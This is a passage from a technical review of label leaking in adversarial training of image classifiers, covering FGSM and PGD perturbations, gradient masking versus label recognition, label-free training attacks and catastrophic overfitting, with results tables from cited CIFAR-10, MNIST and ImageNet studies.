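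Some attacks fool a network with perturbations that don't teach another network what the target class looks like. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps, and the new network scored 23.7% on clean images. He then built perturbations that fooled the original network but not ten others trained for the same task. These fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, but a new network trained on them scored only 2.5% on clean images. It scored 75.9% when he changed the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so it had learned from the visible objects. The perturbations might still identify the label in some other way, which this experiment didn't test.

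Nakkiran also pointed out a consequence closer to adversarial training, where perturbed images keep their true labels. Suppose an attack pushes every training image towards the next class in the list, and a network trains on the results with the correct labels. Labels are only names, so shifting them all by one place turns this into the fixed-target experiment. The network should therefore learn to associate the features of each class with the class before it. By this argument, it would label 43.7% of clean images with the preceding class, classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer. It would have learned to use the perturbation as evidence for the class the attack was moving away from, which a network also needs to do to benefit from FGSM.

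### A theory of what perturbations contain

Later theory explains how one perturbation can contain so much. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed a network with one hidden layer, two classes labelled 1 and −1, and training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have little in common with one another. After long enough training, such a network has a linear decision boundary. An attack on that boundary produces the perturbation

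$$\eta = \epsilon \, y_{target} \, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \rVert}$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and the $\lambda_k$ are positive weights. The sum adds the training images of one class and subtracts those of the other, so the perturbation is the target label times a fixed summary of the training set. This is the linear example again, with the weights $w$ written in terms of the training images. It explains how another network can learn the classes from perturbations. Kumano and colleagues showed that this can work even when the attacker adds the perturbations to random noise, so the new network never sees a natural image.

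Real images are not nearly orthogonal. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same researchers dropped that assumption and considered a single gradient step against the network itself. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation of image $x_n$ points along

$$\frac{T}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k \, \Phi(x_n, x_k) \, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $T$ is the training time, and the target label decides between this direction and its opposite. The factor $\Phi$ measures how far two images activate the same hidden units. It makes the perturbation depend on the image, as the changing Jacobian does in a deep network. But $\Phi$ is always positive, so each training image still enters with the sign of its own label. The remainder $\xi_n$ stays small, while the bound on the main term grows with training time and with the square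 root of the number of pixel values, which suggests that the pattern becomes clearer for larger images.

Dropping the assumption requires a very wide network. The width must grow with the square of the number of inputs, which for CIFAR-10 means more than nine million hidden units before counting other factors, although about 100 were enough in experiments with artificial data. Both analyses cover shallow networks trained on clean images, so they don't show what happens to the code when a network trains on its own perturbations.

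### Multi-step perturbations carry the label too

Multi-step perturbations also contain usable information about the label, even though Kurakin and colleagues saw no label leaking with iterative attacks. The linear model that recovered 91.5% of labels did so from perturbations made with 250 steps of PGD, and Nakkiran's networks learned about the target class from those made with ten. In the first analysis by Kumano and colleagues, several steps produce a perturbation of the same form as one step, because the gradient of a linear boundary is the same everywhere.

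Extra steps may still make the label harder to read. None of these experiments compared single-step and multi-step perturbations from the same network, and all of them used networks without adversarial training. A network trained against PGD might produce perturbations that reveal less about the label.

Even so, a readable label can't be enough to cause label leaking. Adversarial training with PGD also computes its perturbations from the true label, yet the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues were far less accurate under PGD than on clean images. PGD probably prevents the network from exploiting the label because it recomputes the gradient after every step, whereas FGSM takes only one step. If PGD's first step creates a pattern that the network associates with the true label, the loss falls, and the next steps can undo the pattern.

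## How does a network turn the encoded label into correct answers?

A perturbation can contain the label and still succeed as an attack. FGSM follows the network's own gradient, so its step raises the loss on the true label, at least when the step is very small. If FGSM makes a network more accurate, the full step must therefore have the opposite effect from its first small part.

### Why a linear model cannot benefit

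The two-class linear classifier discussed earlier can't benefit from its own FGSM step. Its margin, $ys$, is positive when the prediction is right, and the attack changes it to

$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Every image loses the same amount of margin. Images that the classifier already gets wrong stay wrong, and some that it gets right become wrong.

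FGSM can't make a linear classifier more confident in the true label, even when there are more than two classes. The classifier's cross-entropy loss is convex in the image, so it never drops below its tangent at the original image. Over the full FGSM step, that tangent rises by $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$, so the loss rises by at least as much. With three or more classes, a wrong prediction can occasionally become right even though the loss rises, because probability also moves between the wrong classes.

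In a deep network, the loss can rise and then fall along the FGSM step. Let $g(t)$ be the loss on the true label after a fraction $t$ of the step. The slope at $t = 0$ is $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1$, which is never negative. The total change from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ equals the average slope, so the attack can lower the loss only if the slope turns negative partway and the fall outweighs the initial rise. This requires curvature, which in a ReLU network comes from units that switch on or off as the image changes.

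### A loss that rises and then falls

Suppose the loss along the step is $g(t) = 0.30 + 0.4t - 0.6t^2$. Its slope is $0.4 - 1.2t$, which is zero at $t = 1/3$.

| Fraction of the step | Slope | Loss | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 2/3 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.10 | 90% |

The gradient at the image correctly shows that the loss rises at first. But FGSM takes the whole step at once, goes past the peak and ends where the network is more confident in the true label than it was at the start. A multi-step attack with small steps would turn back near the peak. With thousands of pixels to change, it could also leave this line and look for a higher loss elsewhere.

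Real networks show the same kind of curve. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and plotted their average loss against the size of the FGSM step. The PGD-trained network's loss rose steadily, but the FGSM-trained network's did not. After 4,000 iterations of FGSM training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at a budget of 8/255, but after 60,000 iterations PGD raised it much more.

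*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that on networks that had lost their robustness during FGSM training, PGD tended to finish partway between the original image and the edge of the budget, rather than near the edge as it did on other networks. This would be expected if the loss on those networks peaks inside the budget.

### Recognition and masking

There are two accounts of how training produces such a curve. Kurakin and colleagues proposed the recognition account, in which the network detects the label pattern in the perturbation and outputs that label. In the masking account, the network's loss surface becomes curved enough to cause gradient masking, so the attack fails whichever label it used.

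The two accounts are compatible, as an invented two-class example shows. Let $u$ be the image's position along the direction of the FGSM step, with the unmodified image at $u = 0$, and let the network's score be

$$s(u) = 0.2 + u - k u^3$$

A positive score means class 1, which is the true class. The slope at $u = 0$ is 1 for any $k$, so FGSM moves the image to $u = -1$ if it uses label 1 and to $u = 1$ if it uses label −1.

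| Value of $k$ | Score after FGSM with the true label, 1 | Score after FGSM with the wrong label, −1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | −0.8 | 1.2 | The prediction moves away from the label used |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The step has no net effect |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | The prediction follows the label used |

With $k = 1$, masking occurs without recognition. The full step changes nothing, but a smaller one would fool the network, because the score is about −0.18 at $u = -0.58$. With $k = 2$, both occur. The score still dips below zero partway through the step, but by the end it agrees with whichever label the attack used. A bent loss surface is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a network to recognise the label in its own FGSM step.

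Masking alone, like the cancellation discussed earlier, can at best restore accuracy to its level on clean inputs. A higher score requires information about the correct label.

### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave the masking account its standard form. They pointed out that single-step adversarial training has at least two very different ideal solutions if the network is flexible enough. One is a robust network, for which no allowed perturbation causes a high loss:

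$$L(\theta^*, x_{FGSM}, y_{true}) \approx \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta^*, x + \delta, y_{true}) \approx 0$$

The other is a network on which the attack works badly:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{FGSM}, y_{true}) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta^*, x + \delta, y_{true})$$

Tramèr and colleagues called this second solution a degenerate global minimum. The training loss can be equally low for both solutions because training computes the loss only at the point the attack found. The network's parameters determine both how it classifies the altered image and which altered image it receives, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

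They looked for the degenerate minimum in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-class step, and compared that network with an undefended Inception v3.

| Measurement | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reached by one step, as a share of the loss reached by an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
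| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The approximation ratio in the first row, which Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 1,000 test images, shows that the single step became a worse substitute for the stronger, iterative attack. Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, so the second row shows that after adversarial training the single step's perturbation was almost unrelated to the iterative attack's. The last row shows that the gradient grew, so the single step did not get worse because the loss had become flat around each image. It got worse because the gradient pointed in a less useful direction.

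If the network's own gradient is misleading, an attacker should do better without it. The next table gives the adversarially trained network's error rates under different versions of the least-likely-class step, all at a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| One step from the network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step from an undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| One step from an adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | 35.9% |
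| Two steps from the network's own gradients | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one step from the network's own gradient | 64.8% |

Here, perturbations computed on a different network caused more errors than those computed on the network itself, although knowing a network's parameters normally gives an attacker an advantage.

The attack in the last row uses part of its budget to move away from the image before it computes a gradient. In its FGSM form, it is

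$$x' = x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x_{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{true}))$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise and Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha$ to half of $\epsilon$. The attack computes only one gradient, but it worked better than two ordinary steps. On the undefended network the order was reversed, with an error rate of 80.0% for the random step and 86.3% for two ordinary steps. On the adversarially trained network, the gradient at the image was therefore a worse guide for the first step than random noise, which suggests that the misleading curvature is concentrated close to the image.

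The random step is less useful as a training method. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network against their new attack, its accuracy was more than 90% under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

These results establish masking but provide little evidence about recognition. The network never trained on perturbations made with the true label. Its loss surface was bent, but it did not show the aggregate sign of label leaking, because it made more errors under the single-step attack than on unmodified images.

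Multi-step training might also have degenerate solutions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, claimed to find one on MNIST. Their attack, which uses the curvature of the loss, cut a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 92.8% under PGD. But they limited the total length of the perturbation in that test, while the network had trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. Under the training limit, their attack left accuracy at 91.3%, compared with 92.5% under PGD. They saw no similar result on CIFAR-10.

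### Gradients that reverse along the step

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay suggested the bent loss surface as a possible reason for label leaking. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class step. They then measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at the FGSM image made from it, averaged over 128 test images. The correlation fell quickly as the budget grew, and it was slightly negative for budgets between 1 and 3 out of 255. Where the two gradients point in opposite directions, moving further along the FGSM step lowers the loss.

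The accuracies of a deeper network trained in the same way fit this pattern. The 110-layer ResNet scored 92.3% on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM at a budget of 2, and 95.2% at a budget of 16, so a small step lowered its accuracy and a large one raised it, as in the invented loss curve. The correlation is weaker evidence. It was only slightly negative, and it doesn't account for how steep the loss is, so it can't show whether the fall outweighs the rise.

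Na and colleagues also argued that leaking is "a natural result of the adversarial training", because it appeared even though they had made the training examples without the true labels. However, the 95.2% score came from testing with FGSM, which does use the true labels. When tested with the least-likely-class step at the same budget, the network scored 90.7%, below its clean accuracy.

Recognition could explain this difference. The least-likely-class step usually weakens the evidence for the class the network currently predicts, and during training that class is usually the true one. The network could therefore learn to predict whichever class the perturbation weakens. Under FGSM, the weakened class is always the true class, so this rule would correct some of the network's mistakes. Under the least-likely-class step, the rule would only repeat the network's predictions, including the wrong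 ones. Na and colleagues did not test this explanation.

More recent measurements show that the gradient can become uninformative within 100 batches. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and saved its parameters every 100 batches. Between two successive checkpoints, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a ten-step PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan concluded that the training attack had become "a no-op", so the network was in effect training on clean images. This is the simplest form of the masking account, and it explains the rise in clean accuracy but not label leaking.

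### Experiments that separate the accounts

Recognition and masking predict different results when an experimenter changes the label, the image or the network used to compute the perturbation.

| Experiment | If the network recognises the label | If the network only masks its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Compute FGSM on the same image with a wrong label | The prediction tends to follow the wrong label | The prediction still depends on the picture |
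| Add one image's perturbation to another image | The second image tends to get the label used for the first | The perturbation doesn't favour that label |
| Use perturbations from another network | Accuracy stays high if the other network encodes labels in a similar way | Accuracy falls if the other network's gradient is informative |

The cleanest test is to change only the label. He, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, using ResNet-18 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network then predicted it. A network that ignored the perturbation would predict the random label at most about 10% of the time, because that label is occasionally the true one. An attack that worked as intended would make the figure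 lower still, since FGSM is meant to move the prediction away from the label it uses.

After the networks lost their robustness to PGD, they often predicted the random label. The share reached about 40% in the network trained at a budget of 8/255 and more than 90% in the one trained at 16/255. Some of the random labels were correct by chance. If the networks predicted nearly all of those, they followed the wrong labels about a third of the time at the smaller budget and almost nine times in ten at the larger one. These results are for training images, and He and colleagues reported similar ones for test images.

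This experiment includes the random-label control that the attempts to decode labels from isolated perturbations lacked, so image content that influenced the gradient can't explain the result. He and colleagues called the effect "self-fitting" because the network learns from information that its own parameters put into the perturbation.

He and colleagues also took one test image, attacked it with each of the ten possible labels in turn, and gradually increased the step. For small steps, the perturbation could fool the network. Near the full step, it made the network more likely to predict whichever label they had used. The loss surface was bent, as in the invented example with $k = 2$, and the network recognised the label from the perturbation when the step was large enough.

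At the smaller budget, networks evidently still used the picture. One such network scored 99.3% under FGSM with true labels, where the perturbation and the picture agreed, but 75.9% on clean images. When the perturbation encoded a random label that conflicted with the picture, the network usually predicted the picture's class. He and colleagues suggested that a larger budget puts a stronger label signal into the image, which would explain why the picture mattered so much less at 16/255.

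To find the part of the network responsible, the researchers removed one of the 64 channels in its first layer, the one whose output varied most across images. Accuracy under FGSM dropped from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 percentage points. (The paper's text describes this change as a rise, but its table shows a fall.) Doing the same to a network that had kept its robustness lowered accuracy under FGSM by only 2.6 points. The first network's response to FGSM therefore depended heavily on one small part of it. This doesn't prove that the channel identified the label, because removing a channel that only cancelled the perturbation would also have made the attack effective again.

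He et al. found that multi-step training could fail in the same way if the steps were large enough. At a budget of 16/255, networks lost their robustness when each step was 12/255 or more, and adding steps did not prevent this. This fits the curvature condition, since the loss can rise and fall within one large step as easily as within a single-step attack.

Kurakin and colleagues didn't report a label test for their FGSM-trained ImageNet network, so the original case remains unsettled. The direct evidence for recognition comes from small images and from networks that had already lost their robustness. Recognition also seems to be able to develop after masking. Pan saw the gradient become uninformative within 100 batches, whereas He and colleagues found that the share of random labels predicted grew gradually as training continued.

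Results from moving perturbations between images also support recognition. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that, after a collapse, label information computed from certain samples can be transferred to other images and makes the network much more likely to predict the intended label. A loss surface bent only around the original image wouldn't have this effect. However, the finding concerns certain samples, so it doesn't show that most perturbations contain a label signal that works on any image.

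*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Zhao and colleagues compared the perturbation directions for different classes in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The classes had distinct distributions after five epochs, but the distributions overlapped by epoch 20, after the collapse. If perturbations for all classes look alike, it is hard to see how a network could use them to tell the labels apart.

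Zhao and colleagues proposed that the perturbations still share a small component specific to each class. They kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term meant to push individual perturbations away from it. With this term, the network finished training with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 0.0% without it. This is consistent with a shared component causing the collapse, although constraining the gradients could also stabilise training for other reasons. A faint component may be enough, since in the earlier calculation the label could be read from an isolated perturbation even when only 55% of its signs matched the pattern for the class.

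Results on perturbations from other networks are the hardest to interpret. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did much worse on perturbations from an undefended network, but both accounts predict that. Its high accuracy on perturbations from another FGSM-trained network could reflect a shared code or simply weak perturbations, because a network that masks its gradient also produces weak attacks against other networks. Na and colleagues found that an undefended ResNet correctly classified 16.2% of FGSM images made with another undefended network and 31.6% of those made with an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where an undefended Inception v4 had a 39.2% error rate on perturbations from an undefended Inception v3 and 31.1% on those from an adversarially trained Inception v3.

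A weak attack could explain why accuracy stayed near the clean level, but not why it was 3.3 points higher. The excess suggests that the tested network recognized the label encoded in the perturbations, though it could also have arisen because the network had never trained on clean images. Computing the other network's perturbations with wrong labels would distinguish these explanations. If the tested network then predicted those wrong labels, neither a weak attack nor unfamiliarity with clean images could explain its predictions.

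## Does keeping the true label out of the attack remove the effect?

Keeping the true label out of the attack removed the effect in some experiments but not in others. ImageNet networks trained on attacks that didn't use the true label showed no clear leaking. However, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the least-likely-class step classified 97.9% of FGSM images correctly but only 92.6% of unmodified ones. One likely reason is that these attacks still depend on the model's own prediction, which is often the true label.

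### What to use instead of the true label

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the model's top predicted class, or using all the predicted probabilities. For training, they recommended a targeted step towards the least likely class or a random one.

The most likely and least likely classes depend only on the model and the image, so two identical images with different labels would get the same perturbation. A random class doesn't depend on the image.

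The option of using all the probabilities comes from virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced to make a model's predictions change smoothly around each input. The method looks for the small perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big)$$

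Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula doesn't use the label, so the method also works on unlabelled images.

Replacing the one-hot label with a distribution $q$ changes the input gradient from $J^\top(p - e_y)$ to $J^\top(p - q)$, which is zero when $q$ is the model's own prediction. An ordinary single step therefore doesn't work, and the attack must move the image slightly, usually at random, before it computes a gradient. This takes some extra computation, but *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) needed at most two pairs of forward and backward passes to approximate the gradient of its loss.

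The random move can also hide the label. In the two-class linear classifier discussed earlier, a small random move $r$ followed by a full sign step produces, apart from $r$ itself,

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot r) \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

The two possible perturbations are equally likely for either label, so the perturbation carries no information about the label. A more thorough search would lose this advantage because it would always weaken the predicted class, which changes the probabilities more than strengthening it does.

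### How the prediction can reveal the label

A targeted step also contains information about the model's prediction. By the earlier formula for the input gradient, the step follows the signs of

$$\nabla_x z_{target} - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k$$

Suppose a model assigns an image a probability of 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "cat" and almost zero for "truck", its least likely class. The step raises the truck score with a weight of about 1 and lowers the dog score with a weight of 0.7. If the probability for "dog" were 0.99, the two weights would be almost equal.

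A network could exploit this with the rule suggested earlier, predicting whichever class the perturbation weakens most. Here it would predict "dog" regardless of the true label. A random target has the same problem, because the predicted probabilities enter the formula in the same way.

The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* makes a different objection to using the least likely class as the target. Images of the same class tend to activate a network in similar ways, so they may also share a least likely class. If the least likely class were "truck" for most dogs and "frog" for most ships, the target would help to identify the original class. The post presents this as a personal opinion that needs testing. A random target would avoid this problem.

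### Label-free training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues compared several single-step training methods after 90,000 iterations. They tested all the networks in the table below with FGSM, which uses the true label. The entropy step moves the image in the direction that makes the model's prediction less certain.

| Training attack | Uses the true label? | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
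|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM | yes | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | no | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Entropy step | no | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step towards a random class | no | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least-likely-class step | no | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

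This tests the advice better than the original comparison, which changed the training and test attacks together. Any network that had learned to infer the label from an FGSM perturbation could have done so here, but only the FGSM-trained network scored clearly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The network trained with random classes scored 0.1 points higher on attacked images at a budget of 8, well within the margin of error.

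The random and least-likely targets produced almost the same results, within 0.3 points of each other at every budget. If the least likely class revealed the true label, as the blog post suggests, it made little difference on ImageNet.

The result for the predicted label is hard to explain, and Kurakin and colleagues don't explain it. An attack that uses the predicted label is the same as FGSM on every correctly classified image, so the network must have trained on many ordinary FGSM examples. Yet it scored only 3.0 points higher than the undefended network at a budget of 8.

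Tramèr and colleagues got a very different result on MNIST, where they trained on attacks made with the predicted label to avoid label leaking. In one of their networks, this training cut the error rate under FGSM from 64.7% to 2.2%. That was still above the 0.8% error rate on clean images, so the aggregate error rates showed no sign of leaking. But the loss that FGSM reached, as a share of the loss reached by a strong iterative attack, fell from 17% to 0%, and adding a random step before FGSM raised the error rate to 14.8%. Using the predicted label had not prevented gradient masking. It may have changed the training little, because the predicted and true labels are nearly always the same when a model is about 99% accurate.

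On ImageNet, accuracy also rose with the budget after training on attacks that didn't use the true label. The accuracy of the network trained with the least-likely-class step rose from 72.9% at a budget of 2 to 76.2% at 8. Kurakin and colleagues attributed such increases to label leaking, which seems to conflict with their claim that the effect vanishes without the true label. The test attack here used the true label. But in another experiment, where neither the training nor the test attack used it, accuracy still rose from 73.8% to 76.1% over the same range. The bent loss curve described earlier is enough to explain this rise.

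### Label-free training on CIFAR-10

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of single-step attack, each with and without a random start. The most-confusing-class step targets the wrong class with the highest probability. It still uses the true label, because the attacker needs it to know which classes are wrong. The perturbation budget was 8 out of 255, and the seven-step attack was PGD with steps of size 2.

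| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with random start | Seven steps | Seven steps with random start | FGSM images from an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.2% | 99.1% | 68.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 63.6% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 88.0% |
| Least likely class | 92.6% | 97.9% | 86.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 56.6% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 88.2% |
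| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 73.0% | 37.6% | 40.3% | 84.3% |
| Most confusing class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 46.8% | 48.4% | 87.1% |

The third row is evidence that label-free training isn't enough to prevent label leaking. The network misclassified 7.4% of clean images but only 2.1% of FGSM images, so the attack must have corrected at least 72% of the network's mistakes. Unfamiliarity with clean images can't easily explain this, because the network's 97.9% accuracy on FGSM images is also higher than the 95.2% that the undefended wide network of Mądry and colleagues scored on clean CIFAR-10 images. The network had probably learned to predict whichever class the perturbation weakened, which under FGSM is the true class.

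This doesn't undermine the advice to test without the true label. Wang and Zhang didn't report how this network performed under the least-likely-class step, where the same rule would only have repeated the network's own predictions.

Hiding the true label did appear to improve accuracy on clean images. The FGSM-trained network scored only 55.2% on them, 37.4 points lower than the network trained with the least-likely-class step, even though neither had trained on clean images. Label leaking could plausibly explain the gap, though Wang and Zhang didn't test this. A network that can get the true label from the perturbation can do well in training without learning much from the picture. With the least-likely-class step, the perturbation contains only the network's own guess, so the network still has to learn to classify the picture.

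The random start mattered more for robustness than the choice of label. Replacing FGSM with the least-likely-class step left accuracy under a seven-step attack at 0.0%. Adding a random start to FGSM raised it to 46.4% and removed the aggregate sign of leaking, although FGSM still used the true label. The most-confusing-class step showed no such sign even without a random start. It is unclear how reliable these differences are, because Wang and Zhang mention averaging over several networks for some other results but not for these.

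The same two researchers later dropped labels from the training attack altogether. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) wrote that both targeted and untargeted training attacks typically suffer from label leaking. Their alternative perturbs a group of images together, using the network's internal features and the relationships between the images.

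### Why the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results differ

Both experiments trained with the least-likely-class step and tested with FGSM, but only the CIFAR-10 network showed clear leaking. The two setups differed in several ways.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Training images per class | about 1,280 | 5,000 |
| Clean images in each batch | half | none |
| Training budget | random, up to 16 | fixed at 8 |

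The lack of clean images is probably not the cause. A CIFAR-10 network in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* also showed leaking after least-likely-class training, even though half of each batch was clean and the budgets were random, as in the ImageNet experiment. The blog post reports the same for FGSM training with half of each batch clean. A 110-layer ResNet scored 92.12% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 94.81% under FGSM at a budget of 6. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found no sign of leaking in the overall scores even when they trained without clean images. At a budget of 8, the network scored 76.3% on clean images and 75.9% on attacked ones. But they tested it only with the least-likely-class step, which would not have revealed the true label.

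The size of the budget probably matters. The random budgets on ImageNet averaged only about 5.8. Wang and Zhang saw severe label leaking and gradient masking when they tried single-step training on ImageNet with a budget of 16. They had similar problems at budgets of 12 or 16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but they give no accuracies for these failures. The budget can't be the only factor, because the CIFAR-10 network with random budgets leaked too.

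A network may learn a recognisable pattern more easily for each of ten classes than for each of 1,000. But the number of classes can't by itself determine whether labels leak, because FGSM training caused strong leaking on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

Accuracy on the training images might explain more. If a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, a label-free step nearly always weakens the true class, so predicting the weakened class works almost as well in training as it would with FGSM. If the network gets many training images wrong, the same rule often gives the wrong answer, so training reinforces it less. Networks can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, while Kurakin and colleagues note that ImageNet models typically make many errors on their training images.

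This explanation is conjecture, and it doesn't account for the poor result with the predicted label on ImageNet. One could test it by training with the least-likely-class step on a small subset of ImageNet that the network can fit almost perfectly, keeping the budget and the share of clean images unchanged. If the explanation is right, accuracy under FGSM should rise above clean accuracy.

### The argument for keeping FGSM

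*Gray-box Adversarial Training* accepts that label-free steps may reduce label leaking but argues for FGSM because adversarial training needs strong attacks. The researchers saved versions of a wide ResNet throughout its training on CIFAR-100, used them to compute perturbations at many budgets, and tested the final network on the perturbed images. FGSM lowered accuracy more than steps towards the least likely class or a random class, both for an undefended network and for networks trained on each of the three attacks. The researchers saw similar trends on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

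Wang and Zhang also found the least-likely-class step much weaker than FGSM on CIFAR-10. Three networks trained with a random start were 17.5 to 24.1 percentage points more accurate under it than under FGSM. Wang and Zhang suggested that a small perturbation can rarely make an image look like a very different class. Training with the least-likely-class step also produced a less robust network, with 34.1% accuracy under a seven-step attack, compared with 46.4% for the network trained with FGSM and a random start. The most-confusing-class step was about as strong as FGSM.

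But on ImageNet, the least-likely-class step lowered accuracy more than FGSM did. It reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 27.2% at a budget of 8, whereas FGSM reduced a similar network's accuracy to 37.9%. The argument for using FGSM because it is stronger therefore doesn't hold on ImageNet, the dataset on which Kurakin and colleagues based their advice.

An attack that is strong at the start of training can also become weak by the end. Wang and Zhang's FGSM-trained network classified 99.1% of FGSM images correctly, so by then the attack was no longer useful for training it. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* found a related problem in its FGSM-trained networks, which did poorly on perturbations computed from earlier versions of themselves. Its training method therefore keeps FGSM but computes some perturbations from those earlier versions.

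## How is label leaking related to catastrophic overfitting?

Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting are different problems, but they often affect the same network, which then scores very well under FGSM and close to zero under PGD. Label leaking is a gap between two accuracies measured at the same time, whereas catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of robustness during training. A network that can infer the label from the perturbation may reach very high accuracy under FGSM after its robustness collapses, but the evidence that this ability causes the collapse is weak.

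### A collapse within one epoch

Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. They had trained robust networks using FGSM with a random start, although many other researchers had failed with FGSM training. They found that failure was more likely without a random start, with too large a step, and with certain learning-rate schedules or numbers of epochs. In every failure, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to 0%. This happened on the training images themselves, unlike ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and worse on new data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as overfitting to the weak attack used in training.

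That paper shows a typical training curve for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, test accuracy under ten-step PGD fell suddenly, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images.

Pan recorded the same collapse in three FGSM training runs, between epochs 19 and 21. In the run that Pan plotted, accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the network every 25 batches, and found that the fall took only 75 batches. Accuracy under a weaker, three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so even a short multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse.

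During the collapse, images became vulnerable at different times. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images, and about 16% of those that were robust at the start became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The network had tended to classify these images by a small margin. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a partly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

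### Whether each can occur without the other

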